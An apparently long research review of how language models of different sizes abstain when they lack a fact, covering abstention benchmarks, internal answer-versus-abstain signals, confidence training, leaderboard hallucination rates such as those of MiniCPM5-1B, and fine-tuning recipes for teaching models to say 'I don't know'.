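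Kapikiran and colleagues describe the result as stable calibration, but AUROC measures only discrimination.

The small model is less useful even though both models separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, because fewer of its answers are right to begin with. If each model answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, GPT-4.1 would get about three-quarters of them right and the 3-billion-parameter model about half, assuming that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.67 is also low, since it means that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen right one about a third of the time.

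### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* is often cited as evidence that size doesn't help models abstain. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Others rest on a false premise, require a subjective judgement, have no known answer, or concern events after the model's training.

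The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Averaged over the datasets, it hardly changed between versions of Meta's Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Large closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. More accurate models didn't reliably abstain more often on these questions either. Accuracy and abstention rose together on school mathematics problems with missing information, but on questions about recent events, the more accurate models abstained less.

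*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same benchmark for models of several sizes that were trained in the same way. Abstention was measured with an F1 score, which is lower when a model answers questions it should abstain on or abstains on questions it should answer. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 59, 62 and 61, while the average mathematics score rose with size from 54 to 67. When the prompt told the models to abstain where appropriate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 73 and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.

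Li and colleagues conclude that increasing model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters brings only weak gains. The result at 32 billion is less certain because that model came from a different family (Olmo) and skipped one stage of training. They attribute the weak trend partly to wrong labels in *AbstentionBench*.

However, these results are weak evidence about whether models can tell which facts they lack. Noticing that a question leaves out the dog's weight takes careful reading, and a model could do it without having stored any facts about dogs or prednisone. A question about a museum's opening year is well formed and has an answer, so to abstain, the model has to recognize that it lacks the year. A model could be good at spotting defective questions and still invent opening years, or the reverse. *AbstentionBench* comes closest to testing for missing facts with its questions about recent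 events.

### Facts that the model lacks

A proper test compares a model's abstentions with what it would have said if it had answered. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this by running each test twice and, the second time, requiring the model to answer every question it declined. From the two runs they estimate a "Refusal Index", the rank correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to its errors.

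Across 16 models, Pan and colleagues found no strong link between this index and size. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. The model's family was a better predictor. Anthropic's Claude models did best, while Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models did worse than their accuracy would predict. Prompts that urged caution made models decline more questions but barely changed the index for most of them, which means that most models got little better at choosing when to abstain.

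The smallest model with a published size, Gemma 3, has 12 billion parameters, so this is only indirect evidence about small models. Gemma 3 scored 0.36 on questions about Wikipedia, while four models with 32 to 123 billion parameters scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The gap may not be due to size, because Gemma 3 also abstains unusually badly for a model of its size in other tests.

#### Know2Guess

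*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on 1,080 questions. About a fifth were designed to have no supported answer, because they asked about invented people or events, asked for relations between real things that no source supports, or left out necessary information. The rest came from ordinary question sets.

| Model | Parameters | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Answerable questions right |
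|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 46% | 12% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 81% | 33% | 28% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 11% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 100% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 92% | 6% | 48% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24B | 94% | 4% | 44% |

The two models with 8 billion parameters behave in opposite ways, so training matters more here than size. The larger Qwen2.5 model abstained more than the smaller one on both kinds of question. The smaller one refused 67% of all questions as if they were unsafe, which may reflect errors in following the reply format more than errors in judging what it knew.

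Meng and colleagues call any abstention on an answerable question unnecessary, but some of these abstentions may have been right, because the model might not have stored the answer. Qwen3-8B abstained on 36% of the answerable questions, got 34% right and answered about 30% wrongly, so only a little over half of the answers it gave were correct. It recognized every invented name but was much worse at recognizing when it didn't know the answer to an answerable question.

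The perfect score on unanswerable questions may be partly due to how the questions were worded. A simple classifier that used only words and strings of letters could separate them from the others with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were more typical of the unanswerable ones. Meng and colleagues warn that abstaining on these questions doesn't prove self-knowledge. The models' stated confidence was also badly calibrated at every size. It differed from actual accuracy by an average of 54 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 44 for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral.

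#### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, used invented subjects on a larger scale. They made more than 60,000 plausible names, such as "Polish Amarante municipal election", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that appeared nowhere in over 2 trillion tokens of text. They asked models whether the subject existed, what it meant, and when and where it happened or began. Any reply other than an abstention counted as a hallucination, so the percentages below are shares of all the questions. The table covers invented events, works and places.

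| Model | Wrong when asked whether it exists | Wrong when asked its meaning, date or place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14% | 32% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8% | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 15% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 25% |

Among the Qwen models, errors fell steadily up to 14 billion parameters and then jumped. The largest was no better than the smallest on questions worded as if their subject existed. The larger Llama also did much worse than the smaller one on those questions. No simple relation with size fits both families. Differences between families were again large, with Gemma 3 12B answering 73% of the time on the full benchmark and Llama 3.1 8B only 7%.

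A model can abstain often on invented names because it judges well what it doesn't know, or because it is reluctant to answer in general. The three core models that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. Abstentions can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false claims about related subjects in 11.

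They argue that invented names can stand in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.76 with abstention on real names that occur at most 15 times in the text collection, but at only 0.32 with abstention on common names. The results are therefore relevant to obscure museums, whose names are also unfamiliar to the model. But a small model may have stored many facts about a famous museum and still lack its opening year, and a test of invented names doesn't cover that case.

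#### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

A model could also predict fairly well which questions it will get wrong by identifying those that are hard for all models, without any information about its own abilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) finds that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts the first model's own.

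Such an estimate still has some use in a small model, which is most likely to lack rare facts. But the estimate alone isn't enough to set a threshold for abstaining. A 70-billion-parameter model may reliably answer a question of medium difficulty that a 2-billion-parameter model has almost no chance of getting right, so the small model would have to learn where its own limit lies. OpenAI's suggestion that a small model may find it easier to know its limits fits cases where the model knows nothing about a subject, but most of these tests don't measure that.

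### What happens inside the model

A model that invents an answer may have had no sign that anything was wrong, or it may have answered despite one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism in one of their Claude models that can fail in the second way. By default, the model tends to reply that it can't answer, but if it recognizes a name in the question, a familiarity signal suppresses that default and lets it answer.

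This works if a model that knows a name usually knows the fact too. But Li's comparison of names and founding years suggests that a model can recognize a famous bridge without having stored the year it opened. Recognizing the name would then suppress the model's caution even though it doesn't know the year. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that found models hallucinate when such recognition misfires.

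Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the scores each model gives to every possible token just before it produces the first token of its reply. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin a reply such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

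This difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. It separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81 and did better than chance for every model on all three test sets. But it stayed positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which was not low enough to stop the models from answering them.

To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each attention head (a part that moves information between words) and each feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to promote answering answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. During training, they also applied pressure to keep all the gates open, and then to close them. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure made up about 5% of a typical model. Parts that promote answering were mostly in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstaining came later, often too late to reverse the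 decision to answer.

Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the later parts by as much as 1,000, but the models still answered most of the unanswerable questions they had answered before. A tenfold increase in the output of the parts that favour answering almost eliminated mistaken abstentions. A small classifier that used the activations of both groups worked better. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores, and abstained on answerable questions 2.5 times less often. So the activations contain useful information that the models don't use when deciding whether to answer.

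*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* shows that changing a model's activations can directly influence whether it abstains. It compared Qwen3-4B's activations on 64 pairs of questions that were identical except that one named a real thing and the other a fictional one, such as an invented novel. The average difference gives a "direction" for missing knowledge. Adding this direction to the activations in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Adding random directions had no such effect.

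The missing-knowledge direction partly overlaps with the directions for ambiguous questions and unsafe requests, so strengthening it to make the model abstain when it lacks knowledge also changes how the model handles the other two. At some layers, this also made the model abstain on more questions that it should have answered. A developer who strengthened this direction in a phone model might therefore make the model more reluctant to answer in general.

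#### Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters

The two 3-billion-parameter models in Nguyen and colleagues' study carry the signal, but it is weaker overall, and larger models in the same family generally separated the questions better. The lowest AUROC was 0.64, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama on reading questions whose answer wasn't in the text. Smaller models also seem worse at acting on the signal. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters answered 41% of unanswerable questions, compared with 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion.

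Jung and Gonen's results suggest that a still smaller model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, may recognize many invented names as unfamiliar but fail to use that when a question assumes they are real. The model was wrong 14% of the time when asked whether an invented event, work or place existed, but it supplied an answer about a third of the time when asked for its date or location. The pattern reverses for invented technical terms, where the model was wrong more often about their existence (17%) than about their date (13%) or place (9%). The lower error rate on whether events, works and places existed could also come from a tendency to say "no" to any question about existence.

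Larger models can also fail to act on their uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* reports that two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, further trained to reason at length, abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. The models with the extra training often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

All this evidence comes from questions that are defective or that name something fictional. Researchers have done little to test whether a 1- or 2-billion-parameter model has an internal sign that it lacks one fact, such as a particular year, about a museum it otherwise has information about.

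### Teaching a model to predict its own accuracy

If the information is there but a model doesn't use it, training might teach it to. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried this with ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, all quantized to 4 bits, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. For each model, they trained a small set of added weights and a probe to predict, before the model answered, how much probability it would give to the correct option. They then tested these predictions on topics that were not in the training questions.

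Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model on every test. Part of the gain may come from the change in how confidence was measured, because the models were asked for a number before training and their confidence was read through a probe afterwards.

The trained models had learned two different things. On questions close to the training examples, their confidence followed their accuracy. On more distant ones, it followed the consistency of their answers. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

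C = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. With four options, C is 0 if the model gives each of them 25%, and 1 if it puts everything on one. Now suppose it puts 95% on a wrong option and divides the rest equally. Its consistency is 0.82, although it gives the right option less than 2%.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency but only 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medical questions, the models' confidence again followed consistency.

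The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. They took longer to learn to follow accuracy, and this didn't carry over. Yax and colleagues compare the second kind of learning to watching someone else at work. From enough examples, an observer can learn that a person is bad at long division, but not whether the person knows any anatomy.

Consistency is still a valuable signal for a small model with many gaps in its knowledge. If the model has stored nothing about a museum's opening year, it will probably spread its probability over many years, and its low consistency will reveal the gap. Consistency does not help if the model has stored the wrong year, or has confused two museums and consistently gives the other's year. Guo and Li's theory predicts such errors when memory is limited, because some false statements then get the same confidence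 as facts.

Training on the subjects that an app covers could catch some of these errors. A museum guide app could learn that its dates for small regional museums are often wrong. But such knowledge also takes up memory. Yax and colleagues suggest informally, without a proof, that no model of finite size may be able to hold a complete account of what it doesn't know, because the account would have to fit into the same memory as the facts.

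### Are larger models' errors harder to detect?

Hron and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems opposite to Kadavath's. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on a database of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a song on an album. Because they controlled the training data, they knew it contained the right answer, so they could count any other answer as a hallucination and a failure to remember.

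Larger models that trained for longer made fewer such errors. Even after many passes through a small version of the database, the largest model got about 5% of the facts wrong. Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to spot the wrong answers. The best detectors were full copies of the original model, retrained for this task. Detectors for larger models did worse.

Hron and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. This area depends on how often the model hallucinates, although Hron and colleagues say it doesn't. A detector that flags answers at random has a precision equal to the hallucination rate, so it scores about 0.5 on a model that is wrong half the time and 0.05 on one that is wrong 5% of the time.

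A good detector has the same problem. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of right ones. If half of the model's answers are wrong, 94% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% of the model's answers are wrong, 46% of the flagged answers are wrong, although the detector is just as good at telling right from wrong. Some of the decline that Hron and colleagues found must come from this arithmetic.

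The rest of the effect may be real, because a growing model probably stops making the easy errors first, such as wild guesses about facts it never learned. The remaining errors could more often be confusions between similar facts, which look the same as knowledge in the model's internal states. Hron and colleagues didn't adjust for the different error rates, so their experiments can't separate this from the arithmetic. Their largest model is also small by today's standards.

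Hron and colleagues' finding is compatible with the flat AUROC that Kapikiran and colleagues measured, since AUROC doesn't change with the share of wrong answers. It is also compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that larger models are usually better at recognizing unanswerable questions, because Hron and colleagues tested only facts the models had seen.

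## How often do released small models abstain today?

Some models answer a question despite internal signs that they lack the fact, so the only way to know how often a released model abstains is to ask it many questions. Abstention rates vary widely, even between models of nearly the same size.

### Subtracting wrong answers from right ones

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 generated them from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly right and 28.0 as wrong.

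The models get no documents or tools. The prompt asks for just the answer, but it also tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. It doesn't tell the model how much better. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The overall score is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

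Partly right answers and abstentions score 0, and each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original 2025 test. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The published hallucination rates cover only the questions a model didn't get right, so they must be converted to show how many wrong answers a user would see. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model of undisclosed size, got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions, so its index was about 16 − 22 = −6. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave a rate of 28% in its launch article, which would make the index about −7.5.

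Haiku gave more wrong answers than right ones, so its 26% hallucination rate is not the share of its answers that were wrong. The rate was one of the lowest in the test because Haiku abstained so often, but Haiku would still have scored higher by never answering.

That verdict depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the index could deduct half a point for each one, which would lower the threshold to 33%. Haiku would then score about 5, better than a model that always abstains.

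### Same knowledge, more guessing

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published weights, accuracy clearly rose with parameter count, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better index than other models of its size and some larger ones.

Newer small models show no pattern either. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for MiniCPM5-2B, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, and for several competitors. The table combines these with other results on the original version of the test. The shares of wrong answers and some other figures are calculated from the published ones using the arithmetic above.

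| Model | Parameters | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | undisclosed | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | undisclosed | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | undisclosed | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 9B | 16% | 69% | 82% | −53 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6B | 8% | 20% | 22% | −12 |
| MiniCPM5-1B (non-reasoning) | 1B | under 1% | about 1% | 1% | −1 |
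| Qwen3.5 0.8B (non-reasoning) | 0.8B | 0–6% | 89–95% | 89% or more | −89 |

Haiku and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same number of right answers, but Qwen gave three times as many wrong ones. Haiku may well know more than its 16% accuracy suggests, since it could have guessed correctly on some of the questions it declined.

MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 28% of its attempts right. Qwen3.5 9B attempted at least 85% and got at most 19% of those right. The smaller model's answers were somewhat more reliable, but it gave half as many correct answers overall. Both models answered too often for a test with a 50% threshold, even though MiniCPM5-2B abstained on 71% of the questions.

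These questions are much harder than most of what people ask a model on their phone. The attempt rates measure how often models try to answer when they have stored very little about the subject. The same models probably answer far more of an ordinary user's questions.

### A model that almost never answers

In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. The model can also reason at length before replying, but the 1% applies to its replies without reasoning.

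*OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports an index of −1 for the model, which together with its hallucination rate nearly determines its accuracy. A hallucination rate that rounds to 1% means the model answered at most 1.5% of the questions wrong. An index that rounds to −1 means wrong answers exceeded right ones by at least half a percentage point. So the model answered at most 1% of the questions right, or 60 of the full set of 6,000, and its right and wrong answers together covered at most 2.5%.

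A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would do better than MiniCPM5-1B, with a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0. MiniCPM5-1B attempted few questions, and at most 40% of those answers can have been right, so there is little sign that it chose well which questions to attempt.

Even so, MiniCPM5-1B handled these questions much better than similar models. Artificial Analysis gave other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters index scores between −70 and −89. Qwen3.5 0.8B, which scored −89, got at most about 6% of the questions right and around 90% wrong. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports −83 for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, which Liquid AI designed to run on phones. If MiniCPM5-1B knows about as much as these models, by abstaining it gave up a few right answers per hundred questions and avoided around ninety wrong ones, which is an excellent trade at almost any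 penalty for wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis calls this "the more honest posture". On the discussion page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked why such a small model was beating the leading ones with almost no hallucinations, called it nearly ideal for retrieving knowledge, and offered to add the record to the project's description. A respondent, apparently writing for the developers, turned down the offer and explained that many of the questions are beyond a model of this size, which can get a low hallucination rate by often declining to answer. The respondent added that the rate should be read alongside the model's accuracy and how often it answers.

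In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed benchmark questions that had become too easy for the best models. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) have the lowest hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B is no longer among the lowest three, and Artificial Analysis gives no reason for this on the page.

Gemini 4 Carbon's index of 54 and its hallucination rate together imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is 11 times MiniCPM5-1B's, but it gives at least 59 times as many right answers, on a harder set of questions. Someone choosing between them by hallucination rate alone would pick MiniCPM5-1B, which answers hardly any questions.

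#### Did OpenBMB train it to abstain?

OpenBMB's published account of *MiniCPM5-1B* does not establish how often the model abstains. According to the model card, OpenBMB first fine-tuned the model on 400 billion tokens of example replies. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens the ones that score well, to make specialist "teachers" for mathematics, programming, writing and answering factual questions without documents. Finally, it trained the released model to match all of these teachers.

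The factual questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two standard question sets. OpenBMB lists them among the data it used to improve "reliability", instruction following and user experience, but it doesn't mention abstention or describe how it scored the replies. The scoring matters because, if wrong answers scored worse than "I don't know", a model that could answer few of the questions would soon have learned to decline most of them.

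Alice39s pointed out in *Tech report link incorrectly points to CPM-4* that a link on the MiniCPM5-2B page led to a report on an older model, and was told that MiniCPM5 has no technical report of its own. There is therefore no report to check for when the model started to abstain. But OpenBMB has released the version of MiniCPM5-1B from before reinforcement learning, and running both versions on the same questions would show whether the model started to abstain before or during that stage.

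According to the discussion-page reply, the developers still need to improve the model's ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge. The reply doesn't present the low rate as a goal they had met, so the abstention may be a side effect of training for something else.

### Guessing by developer and generation

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* shows how models from different developers behave when they don't know an obscure fact. For the three most obscure of his seven tiers of questions, Li divided each model's number of wrong answers by its total number of wrong answers and abstentions. This ratio is similar to the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience.

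| Models | Share of missed questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 98–99% |
| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | 3–28%, average 11% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GPT-5 nano and mini | 3–4% |

Li's prompt asked for direct, concise answers, so it encouraged abstention less than the AA-Omniscience prompt did. But about four in ten of these obscure questions were about computer scientists, and those questions included an explicit instruction to say so if the model didn't know the person. The smaller Gemma models abstained so rarely overall that they must have failed to follow this instruction most of the time.

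Li calls the split between wrong answers and abstentions a stable signature of each developer, but OpenAI's split changed between model generations. The full-size GPT-4.1 guessed as much as the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and neither abstained on obscure questions.

OpenAI's own comparison on SimpleQA shows a similar change between o4-mini, which abstained on 1% of the questions, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52%. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. Its selective accuracy was 46%, compared with 24% for o4-mini. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the newer model would score −4 and the older one −51, both below the 0 that a model would score by never answering.

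The two tests give very different estimates of how much OpenAI's newer small models guess. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to 3–4% in Li's test, while gpt-5-thinking-mini did so for 33% on SimpleQA. Li used only his most obscure questions for this measurement, and a model may be more likely to decline a question about an unknown computer scientist than one about a half-familiar subject. The reasoning settings and prompts could also have differed. A single hallucination rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave on other questions.

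### What developers disclose

A developer choosing a small model for an app would probably start with its model card, where its makers describe how they trained and tested it. OpenBMB's cards contain little information about abstention. The card for *MiniCPM5-2B* gives results on 34 tests, including programming, mathematics, general knowledge and web search, but none of these results shows how often the model abstains or hallucinates when it has to answer from memory.

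OpenBMB copied several of those results from Artificial Analysis but left out the model's index of −12, which Artificial Analysis also measured. That index was far better than the −53 of a Qwen model over three times its size, so embarrassment at a bad result can't explain the omission. The card warns that the model's output may be inaccurate and that experts have not reviewed what it writes about health, finance or law. That warning would apply equally to a model that attempts 29% of hard questions and one that attempts all of them.

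Apple's advice to check its on-device model's knowledge of a topic is more specific, but each developer still has to find out how the model responds when it lacks the answer. Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a named test, along with the prompt, would answer most of that question. A developer could then calculate the model's score using whatever penalty for wrong answers suits the app.

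### How much is due to training?

The best evidence that size doesn't determine abstention comes from two OpenBMB models. MiniCPM-V 4.6, which can also process images, has 1.3 billion parameters. It guessed at nearly everything and scored −85 on the Omniscience Index. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a quarter fewer parameters, guessed at almost nothing and scored −1. If having few parameters made models abstain, or prevented them from abstaining, these two should have behaved alike. Something in their different training data and methods caused the difference in guessing.

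Models of different sizes can also abstain about equally. In September, two models in the same series, G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B, had the lowest hallucination rates after MiniCPM5-1B, at 12% and 13%. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* lists the smaller model at 3 billion parameters, and the larger model's name suggests 39 billion, with 5 billion active at a time.

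But size may still affect models that do abstain. In the SimpleQA tests by Kalai and colleagues, the full-size GPT-5 got 49% right and, judging by its score with a penalty of 1, about 44% wrong. It therefore abstained on only about 7% of questions, compared with 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Yet when the two models answered, they were right about equally often, 53% of the time for GPT-5 and 46% for the smaller model.

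This is roughly what we would expect if both models followed the same rule and the smaller one knew less. It resembles the invented example in which two models shared a 50% threshold and the small one abstained twice as often with the same selective accuracy. But OpenAI may have trained the two models differently, and the tests may have used different prompts or settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

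GPT-4.1 and its mini version show no such difference, because both almost always guessed on obscure questions. Storing fewer facts can lead a model to abstain more only if training has taught it to decline when its confidence is low. Most of the sub-2-billion-parameter models that Artificial Analysis compared with MiniCPM5-1B apparently never learned this, or didn't learn it well enough to affect their answers to hard questions.

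The differences between the models may not all be deliberate. OpenBMB doesn't say in its account whether it wanted a model that declines nearly every hard question. The comparisons do show that a billion-parameter model doesn't have to guess when it lacks the answer. They don't show whether such a model can learn to decline the questions it would get wrong while still answering the ones it would get right. MiniCPM5-1B has not demonstrated this, since it gave at most 60 right answers to 6,000 questions.

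## How are models trained to abstain, and does the training work at small sizes?

Developers can train a model to abstain by fine-tuning it on questions whose target reply is "I don't know", or by using reinforcement learning that scores wrong answers below abstentions. Either way, the training has to reflect what that particular model knows.

### Training on examples

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of the first approach. They had a model answer each training question once, then fine-tuned it on the correct answer to each question, adding "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. They also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty. When later papers compare their methods with R-Tuning, the name usually refers to this variant.

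Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used a fuller recipe on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2:

1. Ask the model each of about 88,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, with some randomness so that its answers can differ.
2. Mark a question as known if enough of the ten answers are right. Cheng and colleagues required all ten.
3. Use one of the model's own right answers as the target reply for a known question, and a fixed sentence admitting ignorance for an unknown one.
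4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.

On 11,313 new questions, the trained model got 29% right and 6% wrong, and abstained on 65%. It was right on 83% of the questions it attempted. But it abstained on 43% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten before training.

A further stage reduced this over-abstention. In preference training, the model sees two replies to the same question and learns to favour the better one. Cheng and colleagues marked a right answer as better than "I don't know" when the model knew the answer, and "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer when it didn't. Right answers rose to 39% of all questions, and the model correctly abstained on another 39%. When they only told the original model to say "I don't know" where appropriate, the figures were 37% and 30%. Both figures were higher with preference training, so the model had become better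 at choosing which questions to answer.

Microsoft used both stages for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), phi-4 would "almost never admit to ignorance" without this training. Microsoft ran the model several times on each question, then fine-tuned it to answer the questions it usually got right and decline those it usually got wrong. Microsoft also added made-up questions that the model should always decline.

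The developers illustrate the expected effect with a hypothetical model that guesses on every question and gets 6% right and 94% wrong. After training, it might get 3% right and 3% wrong and decline 94%, since some of the original right answers were lucky guesses. Selective accuracy would rise from 6% to 50%. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, the score per 100 questions would rise from −88 to 0, which the model could also get by never answering.

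Changing a small share of the training data can shift how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 2.5% of the replies in a fine-tuning set into abstentions, choosing those they estimated had the most influence on this behaviour. Four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters then abstained on more unanswerable questions. Rewriting random replies had a smaller effect, and rewriting the chosen replies to encourage answering had the opposite effect. A developer could therefore change a small model's abstention rate by accident. The main measure covered only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show whether the models got better at judging when to abstain or just abstained more.

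### Why the labels must come from the model itself

A large teacher model can be wrong about which questions a small student should decline, because the two models have stored different facts. Suppose the training set asks for the opening years of ten museums. The teacher has stored seven of the years and the student three, and they overlap on two. If the student is trained to answer only the questions the teacher can answer, it will learn to answer five whose answers it hasn't stored and to decline one whose answer it has.

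| Museums | Teacher has the year | Student has the year | Target reply, from the teacher | What the student practises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | The year | Recalling a fact |
| 5 | Yes | No | The year | Stating a year it lacks |
| 1 | No | Yes | "I don't know" | Withholding a year it has |
| 2 | No | No | "I don't know" | Abstaining correctly |

Six of the ten target replies are wrong for this student. Five train it to guess, and one trains it to abstain on a question it could answer. When the teacher stores many more facts than the student, most of the errors train the student to guess, which fits Wee and Baghdadi's results.

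Cheng and colleagues found the opposite effect when they trained Llama 2 on labels from two other models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Baichuan 2. Both sets of labels had more questions marked unknown than Llama's own labels did.

| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 29% | 6% | 65% | 83% |
| Mistral | 18% | 3% | 78% | 85% |
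| Baichuan 2 | 9% | 2% | 89% | 84% |

With Baichuan's labels, the model gave two-thirds fewer right answers, and its selective accuracy hardly rose. If it had been just as good at separating the questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't, abstaining that much more should have made it much more accurate on the questions it did answer. The borrowed labels therefore seem to have damaged that ability as well as making the model more cautious.

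### Questions a model gets right only sometimes

Models answer many questions correctly only some of the time. Suppose a model gives the right opening year in five answers out of ten. R-Tuning tests each question only once, so it would label this one known or unknown by chance, and a similar question might get the opposite label. Cheng and colleagues' strict rule would label the question unknown even if the model got it right nine times out of ten. Other researchers have labeled a question unknown only if all 256 of the model's answers were wrong.

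The cutoff in step 2 is a confidence threshold. A penalty of 3 for wrong answers sets it at 75%, so a developer with ten sample answers should mark a question as known if at least eight are right. With a penalty of 1, at least six should be right. The cutoffs are the same for models of any size.

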